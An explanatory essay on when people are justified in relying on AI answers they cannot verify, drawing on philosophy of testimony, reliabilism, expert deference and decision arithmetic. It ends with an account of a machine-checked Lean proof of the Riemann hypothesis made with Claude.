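# Trusting AI answers we cannot check

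## What it means to rely on an answer you cannot check

A company asks an AI system to write a new feature for its payment software and gets several thousand lines of code within minutes. Its engineers read some of them, run a few tests and release the feature to customers. The code may well be right, but nobody at the company has confirmed that it is. AI systems now produce code faster than people can review it, and companies often ship it anyway, as Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

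The *verifiability gap* is the difference between what an adviser can conclude and what the person relying on the adviser can check. The adviser may be a person, an institution or a machine. Patients have always faced this gap with their doctors, and much of the philosophy that bears on AI advice comes from work on doctors, physicists and expert witnesses. AI widens the gap because some systems reach conclusions that few people could reach, and many more produce ordinary work in quantities that nobody has time to inspect. People act on these answers anyway and would often be worse off if they refused, but it is hard to say when they are justified in doing so.

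### Why answers go unchecked

An answer can go unchecked for different reasons. Sometimes nobody can check it, because it involves too many steps for any human to retrace or because no agreed answer exists to compare it with. Sometimes other people can check it but the person relying on it cannot. A patient cannot judge a cardiologist's reading of a scan, for example, though a second cardiologist can. The engineers in the example could read every line of the code, but that would take weeks and cost more than the feature is worth. A forecast can eventually be checked against what happens, but too late to help with the decision. And sometimes somebody withholds the evidence, as when a lender rejects an applicant based on a score and keeps the formula secret.

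The remedy depends on why someone cannot check the answer. A second opinion helps the patient, a bigger budget helps the company, and a regulator can force the lender to open its files. None of these remedies helps when nobody can check the answer.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theory of the "measurability gap" between what AI agents can do and what humans can afford to verify. The size of the gap depends on the cost to automate a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and the cost to verify it, which human time and slow feedback keep high. Firms can safely hand over tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify. When verification is too expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy cheaply automated work unverified, since each firm keeps the gains and passes part of the risk to others. They also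 expect there to be fewer competent checkers, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to check.

This is a model rather than a measurement, and checking need not stay difficult for every kind of task. Some answers come with a *certificate*, which lets a weaker party confirm the answer without repeating the work. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to confirm that they are right. *Automation and Validation*, a short essay on the subject, argues that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable commercially to someone who can spot the other 10%. A machine-checked proof is the most demanding kind of certificate now in use, but most advice comes with no certificate.

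### Opaque processes and uncheckable outputs

People often confuse the complaint that nobody can see how an AI system reached its answer with the complaint that nobody can tell whether the answer is right. Either can be true without the other. A process is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow how it produced the answer. An output is *checkable* if the person can test the answer itself, in time to act on it, without retracing that process.

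| | Output can be checked | Output cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Process can be followed** | A long division on paper, which multiplication confirms | An astronomer's calculation, today, of an eclipse in 2130 |
| **Process is opaque** | A neural network's hint of a link between two properties of knots, which mathematicians then prove | A risk score that leads a parole board to keep a prisoner in custody, so that nobody sees what the prisoner would have done if free |

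The knot example comes from *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022). In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and researchers suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from the geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so some connection very probably existed. The researchers then measured which inputs most affected the network's accuracy. Three stood out, and the mathematicians used them to form a conjecture, which they refined and proved by ordinary means.

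The network does not appear in the proof, so nobody needed to understand it. Duede concludes that opacity does little harm when a system's output only suggests where to look, but is a serious problem when the output is the finding. That seems right, but it helps only people who can establish the result some other way, and the parole board cannot. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, observes that even the engineers of such risk-assessment programs may know the training data and the settings without knowing how each affected a given score.

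Philosophers had a precise notion of opacity before neural networks became the main case. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced it in 2004 for computer simulations, in which "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). His 2009 paper *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* gives two definitions. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

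The weaker definition is very easy to satisfy, since few drivers know everything relevant about how their brakes work. The stronger one describes something newer. A driver could study the brakes, but no person or group of people could work through the computations of a large simulation. Humphreys calls the resulting situation, in which humans have to evaluate methods that exceed human abilities, the "anthropocentric predicament". Both definitions are relative to someone. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that a system is opaque only to a particular agent, so the same program can be opaque to a loan applicant and much less so to its developer.

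A programmer who writes a weather simulation knows what each variable stands for, and only the number of steps prevents them from following the calculation. Neural networks add a difficulty that many simulations lack, because their variables may not stand for anything people have a word for. Humphreys later named this "representational opacity", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) concludes that nobody can then say how the model accounts for what it describes. Publishing the network's internal numbers does not solve this. Duede notes that these networks are already fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense, because anyone with access can read every number, yet doing so reveals almost nothing about why the network gave its answer.

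### Depending on someone who knows

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the standard argument that it can be rational to believe what you cannot check. In Hardwig's case, an expert believes a claim on good evidence. A layperson has not done the inquiry that produced the evidence, is not competent to do it, cannot assess the evidence, and may not even understand it. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and Hardwig holds that this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational the more their society knew, which is absurd.

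Hardwig also argues that a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers to experts, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Experts have to rely on others too. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured the behaviour of short-lived particles. After 50 person-years of work on the equipment, about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 more collecting the data, and one of the groups that analysed the results spent about another 60. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig leaves open whether a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or whether only the community knows it.

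Hardwig says that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" and argues that one can accept the mutual dependence of experts without the paradoxes. The objection has force, because evidence ordinarily makes us more confident of a claim, and learning A's opinion ought to do that for B if A is usually right about such matters.

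The argument carries over to AI only if it meets a condition that Hardwig states almost in passing, that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When a patient relies on a doctor who relies on a researcher, the researcher has it, but if the doctor relies on an opaque program instead, perhaps nobody does. Ross thinks the analogy still holds. On this view, patients trust doctors because licensing boards and similar institutions verify their expertise, not because patients follow the reasoning, and comparable institutions could vouch for an opaque system. But human experts also check each other's reasoning. Hardwig relies on this when he says that an expert's bias matters less among peers, who can test the expert's arguments and will discover the bias. No peer can test an essentially opaque process this way, so an institution that vouches for one has to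 judge it by how its outputs turn out, which is a narrower basis than a medical board has.

Asking the adviser to explain does not necessarily help, either. A Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, describes a physician who gives the reasons for a particular cancer treatment, including its doses and timings. A patient without the training to see why those reasons are good is hardly better off than before.

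### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers distinguish trusting an adviser from merely depending on it. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrates the difference with an anecdote about Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In Baier's account, people who trust someone depend on that person's good will towards them, and can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Later writers often turned this into the claim that every breach of trust is a betrayal, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier did not say so.

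People can also keep relying on someone after they stop trusting them. In another of Baier's examples, people go on buying food from the local shop after somebody poisoned goods on its shelves. They have no other shop, and they count on the new security guards, or on the owner's fear of losing money.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI, partly because philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* shows. *Reliance* is the safer word for the general case, and means acting as if an answer is right, whatever its source. *Trust*, strictly, means relying on a source that one also holds answerable, and which can therefore betray as well as fail. A user can rely on a program as Kant's neighbours relied on Kant, and also trust the company that sells it. In everyday speech, "trust" covers any reliance without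 checking, which does little harm as long as nobody concludes that a program has good will because people rely on it.

### Does testimony need support?

Philosophers call being told something *testimony*, and treat it as a source of belief distinct from seeing it or working it out. Most people know their date of birth only through testimony. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs independent reasons to think a speaker is reliable before believing what the speaker says.

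David Hume held that we are justified in believing testimony only because experience shows that what people report usually matches the facts, a view philosophers call reductionist. Thomas Reid and, more recently, C. A. J. Coady held the opposite, that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses two modern versions of this second view. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley holds that it is reasonable to let others' opinions influence us even when we have no special information about their reliability.

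The main argument for trusting testimony by default is that nobody has enough first-hand evidence to show that testimony is generally reliable. Goldman is not sure this is true. A small child hears adults talk about the cat while both are looking at it, and may collect a good deal of evidence that people speak about what they are in a position to know. This reply does not help justify trust in AI, because evidence about how people talk is not evidence about how a language model produces sentences.

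In practice the two sides come closer together than the dispute suggests, because a default entitlement is easy to lose. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone describes the passing traffic. You may be entitled to believe the description, until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold is a *defeater*, a reason that removes the justification you would otherwise have had. When two experts contradict each other the default gives no guidance at all, since nobody can be entitled to believe both. Whichever theory is right, a person faced with an important answer will want evidence about its source. (Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs, would add that the source has to *be* reliable, whatever the hearer has found out.)

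### What a novice can go on

Goldman asks what evidence a novice, while still a novice, can have for believing one expert over another. He lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties who know the field, the experts' interests, and their track records.

Arguments are the weakest of these for most purposes. Much of what an expert says is *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows more, even to a novice who cannot judge the answers. Goldman admits that novices can misread this sign, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can look like an expert.

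A novice can go badly wrong by counting how many people agree with an expert, because a second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when that expert is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman shows why with probability theory. Suppose a novice starts at even odds on a claim, and an expert endorses claims of this sort 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. The expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the novice's confidence to 80%. A second expert of the same quality, who reached the same view independently, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A follower who would have agreed with the first expert in any case multiplies them by 1, so the novice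 stays at 80%.

The same rule applies to consulting a second AI system. If both systems learned from much the same data, they may well make the same mistakes. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues warn that checking AI with AI can produce false confidence.

Degrees, licences and ratings are appraisals by other experts. They save the novice a lot of work, but Goldman treats them as a further form of agreement among experts, with the same weakness. If the members of a field share an error, they will award credentials to people who share it too. An outsider can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing about interests is less useful when both experts have something to gain, or when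 a whole discipline shares a bias.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some past answers without expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be open to anyone at another. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly must have some way of knowing them. Similarly, a person who doesn't understand air conditioners can still notice that a repaired one is running again. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can place some confidence in the people those experts train or recommend.

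The method works only if the answers eventually become known and the novice can find them. A juror, for example, cannot research the past performance of two expert witnesses. Some philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices should not try to settle the question themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give novices a better-justified judgment.

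### When a check is worth its cost

Often a check is possible and the only question is whether to pay for it. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of the check. On average the check prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth making when

*C* < *p* × *d* × *L*

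Suppose that a wrong answer would cost $10,000, and that a check costs $300 and catches 80% of errors. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $400, which is more than it costs. If the adviser is right 97% of the time, the average saving drops to $240, and it is cheaper to rely on the answer without checking. The two options cost the same on average when the adviser is right 96.25% of the time.

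Higher stakes move that point a long way. With a million dollars at risk, the same check saves $800 on average even when the adviser is right 99.9% of the time. A checker that shares the adviser's blind spots, and so catches only 40% of errors, saves $200 in the 95% case, which is less than its $300 cost. If the original check also rejects one right answer in ten, and each false alarm wastes $2,000, that adds an average of $190 to its cost in the 95% case, and it then costs more than it saves.

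The formula compares checking an answer with relying on it, but leaves out the option of ignoring it. Suppose a right answer is worth only $200 to the user, and ignoring the answer costs nothing. At 97% reliability, relying on it gains an average of $194 from right answers and loses an average of $300 from wrong ones, for a net loss of $106. Checking costs more than it saves, but that does not make the answer safe to act on, and the sensible course is to ignore it.

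Estimating *p* is harder. A company that never checks its adviser's answers doesn't know how often they are wrong. It could first check a random sample. If it checks 200 answers and finds 10 errors, and its check catches 80% of errors, the sample probably contains around 12 or 13 errors, a rate of a little over 6%. At that rate, checking the remaining answers is worth the money. Checking the sample also helps the company estimate the error rate in the answers it hasn't checked, a benefit the formula omits. This works only if those answers resemble the sample, and it can't be done for kinds of answers that nobody can check.

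## Oracles in history and in thought experiments: is reliability enough?

### Croesus tests the oracles

Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, wanted to know whether to attack the Persians before they grew too strong. Herodotus writes in *The Histories* that he first tested seven oracles, shrines where people put questions to a god. He sent messengers to ask each oracle, on the hundredth day after they left the capital, what Croesus was doing at that moment, and to write down the reply. Once they had gone, he thought of something that nobody could guess. On the hundredth day, he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid.

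The priestess at Delphi replied in verse that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze beneath and bronze above. Croesus concluded that only Delphi and the shrine of Amphiaraus had passed, though Herodotus could not find out what Amphiaraus's oracle had answered. Croesus sent both shrines lavish gifts and asked whether he should march against the Persians and seek allies. Both replied that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked, and that he should befriend the most powerful of the Greeks. He then asked Delphi whether his reign would last. The priestess told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, whom the Persians had conquered, and he took this to mean that he was safe.

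He attacked, lost, and became a prisoner. The great empire he had destroyed was his own. When he complained to Delphi, the priestess replied that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. The mule was the Persian king Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father of lower rank. Arieti notes in *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus*, part of a commentary on Herodotus, that Cicero believed somebody had made up the whole story of the oracles. Even if it was invented, the story describes a sensible procedure that ended in disaster.

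### From a question he could check to one he could not

Croesus designed his test well. He knew the answer, and no oracle could have worked it out by reasoning. His messengers could not reveal it, because he chose the meal after they left. The meal was also too odd to guess, which matters when someone tests several advisers at once. If he had asked a yes-or-no question, each of the seven oracles would have had an even chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passed would have been more than 99% (1 − (1/2)⁷). If the chance of guessing the meal was one in a million, the chance that any of the seven guessed it was about seven in a million.

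Passing the test showed that Delphi could answer that question. Croesus inferred that it could also answer the one about the war, although that question was about the future and he had only tested whether the oracles could perceive a distant event in the present. He judged how far to trust the new answer using a very broad *reference class*, the group of past cases used to estimate the reliability of a new one. His class was questions put to Delphi, and he had checked only one of them.

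Delphi's record on a narrower class of questions, those about wars of conquest, would have worried him. Herodotus says the Spartans had earlier asked about conquering Arcadia, and the priestess promised them the plain of Tegea to measure with a rope. They marched on Tegea carrying chains for their captives and lost the battle. The captured Spartans were put in those chains and measured the plain by working in its fields.

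The inference also failed in a less obvious way, because Croesus had no means of checking his reading of the second reply. He knew what he had cooked, so he could tell both what the first reply meant and that it was true, but he read into the second what he hoped for. Strictly speaking, both replies were true, so someone who scored Delphi on the truth of its words would have found no errors, even though Croesus lost his kingdom. It is therefore not enough for an adviser's statements to be true. The whole process that leads from the question to the person's final belief has to be reliable, including how the person interprets the answer.

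Arieti is more sympathetic to the king. The oracle advised Croesus to find allies, which he would not need in order to lose his own empire, so the reply pointed clearly to a Persian defeat. Arieti asks what more Croesus could reasonably have done. He could easily have asked whose empire would fall, as the priestess suggested, but when he did ask a further question, he got a riddle about a mule. He would have learned more from a second test that resembled the real question, such as asking who would win another war that was about to end. That would have taken time, and he wanted to strike before the Persians grew stronger.

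### Reliabilism

If Delphi had spoken plainly and had nearly always been right about wars, reliabilists would be inclined to say that this alone justified Croesus in believing it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs. On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it far away, because people make fewer mistakes at close range. Goldman sets no exact threshold, and he accepts that a reliable process will sometimes produce a belief that is justified but false.

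Reasoning needs a condition of its own, since even perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman requires reasoning to be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it usually yields true conclusions when its premises are true, and he requires the premises themselves to be justified. Croesus reasoned well enough from the premise that the god meant the Persian empire, but he had no good way of arriving at that premise.

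According to reliabilism, people can be justified in a belief without knowing that they are. Someone who has forgotten where they learned a fact, and could not defend it if asked, may still be justified in believing it. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who wants to defend reliance on opaque systems, because users could be justified in believing a reliable program without understanding it, or even being able to say why they believe it.

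How reliable a belief-forming process is depends on how broadly we describe it, which is known as the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates it with a man called Smith who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon. The process behind his belief could be perception, vision, or the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each has its own success rate. If the description is so narrow that it covers only one case, the success rate is either 100% or zero. Croesus faced the same problem when he chose a reference class, and so does someone who asks a chatbot, in Finnish, whether two drugs interact.

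One proposed solution is to classify processes as ordinary people do. In an experiment the encyclopedia describes, Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. This approach works for seeing and remembering, which have everyday names, but not for software released last month. The philosopher Jack Lyons would instead classify a process by the procedure the mind carries out and the conditions that affect it, such as lighting for vision. For a chatbot, that would mean classifying by the model, the type of question and anything else known to change the error rate, much as careful testers already do.

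Reliabilists also disagree about where the process that forms a belief takes place. Goldman counted only what happens inside the believer's head. But a user may read a good program's answer and a bad program's answer in the same way, so the difference in reliability must lie outside the user. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that the reliability of a belief based on testimony depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed it. Reliabilism seems to need a similar extension to cover reliance on AI.

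Goldman himself hesitated over the case most like an oracle, that of an infallible Pope. Believing whatever such a Pope asserted would never produce a false belief, but Goldman did not think this would make the beliefs justified. He suggested counting toward justification only processes that can work on inputs with any content, which rules out one that works only on the Pope's assertions.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

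*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), a survey of the debate, examines two thought experiments that turn Goldman's doubt into an objection to the whole theory. In the first, which Laurence BonJour published in 1980, Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. He has never checked them and has no evidence for or against his having such a power. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it.

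Norman's belief about where the president is comes from a perfectly reliable process, clairvoyance, but BonJour holds that the belief is irrational. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so. If he does not, he has no way, as far as he can tell, of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as a hunch.

Keith Lehrer raises the same difficulty with an example that uses a machine in place of a psychic power. During an operation, a surgeon secretly implants in Mr Truetemp a very accurate thermometer connected to a device that puts the readings into his mind as thoughts. He later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He believes this without ever checking it, though he has no reason to suppose that he can judge the temperature better than anyone else.

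Some reliabilists reply that a process must have the right kind of origin. On one version of this view, a process must be reliable in the conditions in which it can fulfil its function. The function of human vision, for example, is to represent what is around us. Norman's clairvoyance may have no function, in which case it fails this requirement. But the surgeon built Mr Truetemp's implant to report the temperature, and it does so accurately in the conditions she designed it for, so it meets the requirement. Requiring a function would also exclude few AI systems, since nearly all of them have a purpose that somebody gave them.

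Lyons requires instead that beliefs of this basic kind come from a system that develops through learning and innate constraints, which excludes the implant. To support this, he imagines aliens who evolved clairvoyance and use it as people use their eyes. Their hunches seem justified. Beddor responds with an alien who is born without clairvoyance but acquires a better form of it an hour later from exposure to radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem as justified as her relatives', despite their strange origin.

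A more promising reply appeals to defeaters, such as the blindfold on the speaker who describes the traffic. Goldman had already seen the need for them in 1979. He imagined a man, Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are not real. The memories are accurate, but Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, so he should stop believing his memories. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. In 1986 he applied the idea to Norman. He argued that Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that his strange convictions kept turning out to be true.

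Beddor tests this diagnosis by imagining Norman as a baby who senses by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to notice that evidence is missing. Beddor thinks the baby's belief is justified, or at least much closer to justified than the adult's. If that is right, the problem with the adult's belief is that he should have noticed the missing evidence. Some people don't share this intuition and still find the baby's clairvoyant belief more doubtful than his beliefs from sight and hearing.

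Goldman's condition also gives the wrong result in some cases. In one of Beddor's examples, a gallery visitor sees a red sculpture, and a staff member wrongly tells her that it is a white one under red lights. She should now doubt her eyes. Then the curator explains that the staff member was thinking of a different exhibit, which should restore her confidence. But believing the staff member, who is usually right, is still a reliable process available to her, and using it would make her give up her belief. Under Goldman's condition, her belief is therefore still defeated. In another example, a man can reliably predict what a certain sceptical philosopher would advise, and if he thought about that advice, he would stop believing that there is a tree in front of him. He never thinks about it and has no reason to, but his belief would still be unjustified under the condition.

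The obvious repair is to consider only the processes that the believer *should* have used. That defeats the original aim, which was to explain justification without first assuming what people should believe. But this problem need not stop someone from deciding whether to rely on an answer. Even without a definition of "should", a lawyer who learns that chatbots sometimes invent court cases has a reason to doubt the citations a chatbot gives her, and she loses that reason once she finds the cases in a law library.

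### What a user has that Norman lacks

Norman's difficulty disappears if he writes down each hunch, checks it against the next day's newspaper, and finds after a year that all of them were right. He still has no idea how he does it, but he can now argue that his next hunch is probably right because hunches like it always have been. Mr Truetemp could do the same with a thermometer. Goldman makes the general point in a footnote. If people in some possible world discovered from experience that wishful thinking was reliable there, and based their beliefs on that discovery, nobody should object to those beliefs.

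A user who has seen a program's answers checked is like Norman with his diary. Computational reliabilism, a recent defence of relying on opaque programs, builds on much the same idea. A user who believes a program only because its answer sounds right is more like the original Norman, and may well be worse off, because this user has probably heard that such programs make things up. Both users may get the same true answer from the same program. The program's reliability makes that answer likely to be right, but only the first user has a reason to act on it.

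Evidence that a source is reliable must not come from the source itself. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the bootstrapping problem, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full," she infers that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. Eventually she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Some philosophers say her mistake is using a method that could not have shown the gauge to be unreliable. Croesus at least gave the oracles a test they could fail, and most did. People make Roxanne's mistake with a chatbot when they remember it being right many times but their only evidence that it was right is that they believed it.

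### Deferring to a better adviser

If you have good evidence that an adviser is more reliable than you are, you still have to decide what to do with your own opinion. According to the *pre-emption* view, you should set it aside and let the adviser's view replace your own reasons, not just add to them. Joseph Raz developed the idea in his work on legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Their main argument, based on track records, is that if the adviser is right more often than you are, any compromise between its view and yours will make you right less often than following it would.

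Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and others defend the rival *total-evidence* view, in which the adviser's opinion is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very weighty one, to combine with everything else you know. Even a better adviser may have missed something you know. Lackey adds that people raised to trust a corrupt authority could never reason their way out if they had to set their own reasons aside. Jäger objects that people who give up their reasons for only a verdict may end up understanding less than before.

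A simple case shows how much is at stake. Suppose a question has two possible answers that you initially think equally likely. The adviser picks the right one 90% of the time and you do so 60% of the time, whichever answer is right, and each of you judges independently. You disagree. Either the adviser is right and you are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or you are right and the adviser is wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. You cannot both be right, so the probability that the adviser is right is

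0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86%

When you agree, the same reasoning gives 0.54/0.58, or about 93%. A follower of the pre-emption view would be 90% confident in both situations.

In this example, you pick the adviser's answer every time on both views, so you are right in 90% of cases. But on the total-evidence view, your own opinion affects how confident you should be, and that can change what you do. A surgeon who disagrees with the adviser might operate only when she is at least 88% sure of a diagnosis. On the pre-emption view she would go ahead, but on the total-evidence view she would order another scan. If your own judgment is no better than a coin toss, you should be 90% confident on both views whether or not you agree with the adviser, so a complete novice loses nothing by pre-emption.

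The track-record argument is strongest as a warning about how people weigh evidence. Suppose you side with yourself in one disagreement out of five, choosing the ones where you feel most sure, and that feeling is no guide to who is right. Your accuracy falls from the adviser's 90% to 84%. The argument is weak when you have special knowledge about the case in hand. Suppose a patient knows of a drug allergy that is missing from the records, and patients in this kind of situation are right 95% of the time. If the adviser, working from the records, disagrees, it has only a 0.045/0.14, or about 32%, chance of being right. Its overall record is unchanged, but that record comes from cases unlike this one.

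*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies the dispute to machines. Lange thinks pre-emption looks especially tempting with AI, because some systems are so accurate and do not get tired, but that the standard objections also become more serious. Users impressed by a system's record may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account, and an opaque system may offer no reasons to replace the ones they give up. Lange also argues that machines do not show the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal when a human expert is unreliable. This is truer of a program that classifies scans than of current chatbots, which often express doubt, though it is hard to know how closely that doubt tracks their chance of error.

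Lange therefore prefers a total-evidence view, and turns it into a rule. A user should defer to an AI system that has earned the status of an authority unless one of four things is true:

- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

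The first condition would have stopped Croesus. Otherwise the rule is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests, since a user to whom none of the four conditions applies defers. In the worked example, a user following the rule would ignore a 60% judgment based on the same facts that the adviser had, although it should lower the user's confidence from 90% to 86%. That may be acceptable in a rule that busy people can follow. Lange thinks that few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, and that well-tested medical imaging programs come closest.

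Philosophers also question whether a machine can be an authority at all. They usually define an authority as someone who gives testimony, and most hold that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which AI systems may lack. Rico Hauswald proposes a wider definition under which AI systems can count as epistemic authorities alongside people. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help much with the practical questions, and suggests treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers wherever the comparison is useful. The arithmetic above needs only error rates, so it applies either way, as it would to a barometer.

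### Advisers who give probabilities

Many advisers give probabilities instead of plain answers. In probability theory, the adviser is an *expert function* for you, with respect to some event *A*, if for every number *x*

P(*A* | the adviser reports *x*) = *x*

Here P is your own probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". If you learn only that the adviser puts the chance of rain at 70%, your own probability of rain becomes 70%. You and the adviser have to mean the same thing by *A*, and Croesus went wrong because he misunderstood what the oracle meant.

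The equation applies when you have no other relevant information. The dispute over pre-emption is about how to treat your own evidence, *E*. On the pre-emption view, you still keep to the adviser's number, so that P(*A* | the adviser reports *x*, and *E*) = *x*. That is right if the adviser has already taken *E* into account, or if *E* makes no difference once you know the report. The adviser in the earlier example satisfies the first equation but not the second, because its report alone justifies 90% confidence and your independent disagreement lowers that to 86%. Lange points to a formal model of deference by Bokros (2021) that also supports the total-evidence view.

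An adviser can also fail the first equation. Suppose that you look back over many past reports and find that events it put at 80% happened only 60% of the time. If the new case resembles those, then

P(*A* | the adviser reports 80%) = 60%

and you should use 60%. You are still relying on the adviser, but you are reading its reports as you would read a clock that you know runs fast. The correction can reverse a decision. A project that costs $70,000 and returns $100,000 if it succeeds gains $10,000 on average if the chance of success is 80%, and loses $10,000 on average if it is 60%. How many past reports it takes to establish such a correction is a matter for the statistics of track records.

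You can still add your own view after the correction. A 60% chance is odds of 3 to 2 in favour. Suppose your independent judgment, which is right 60% of the time, is that *A* will not happen. You then multiply those odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, which makes them even. If you had started from the uncorrected 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, you would have ended up about 73% sure that *A* would happen.

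## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026: a proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as a paper. No person has read it all. At ten seconds a line, that would take about 24 years of full-time work.

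Mathematicians accepted the proof within days. The code is a certificate that a program far simpler than Claude can check, so they didn't need to know how often Claude is right about number theory. They still needed good reasons to trust that program and to believe that the statement it had checked was really the Riemann hypothesis.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A formula estimates the number of primes below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis puts a tight limit on its error. For a million, the formula gives about 78,630 primes, while the true count is 78,498. The error is about 130, within the hypothesis's limit of about 550.

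The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the *zeta function*. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

There is exactly one way to extend the function smoothly to all complex numbers except 1. (A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and *a* is its *real part*.) The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesised that all these other points have a real part of 1/2. Computers had confirmed this for more than 12 trillion of them, but such checks could never rule out an exception further along. Alpöge and Claude proved that there are none. Their method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions.

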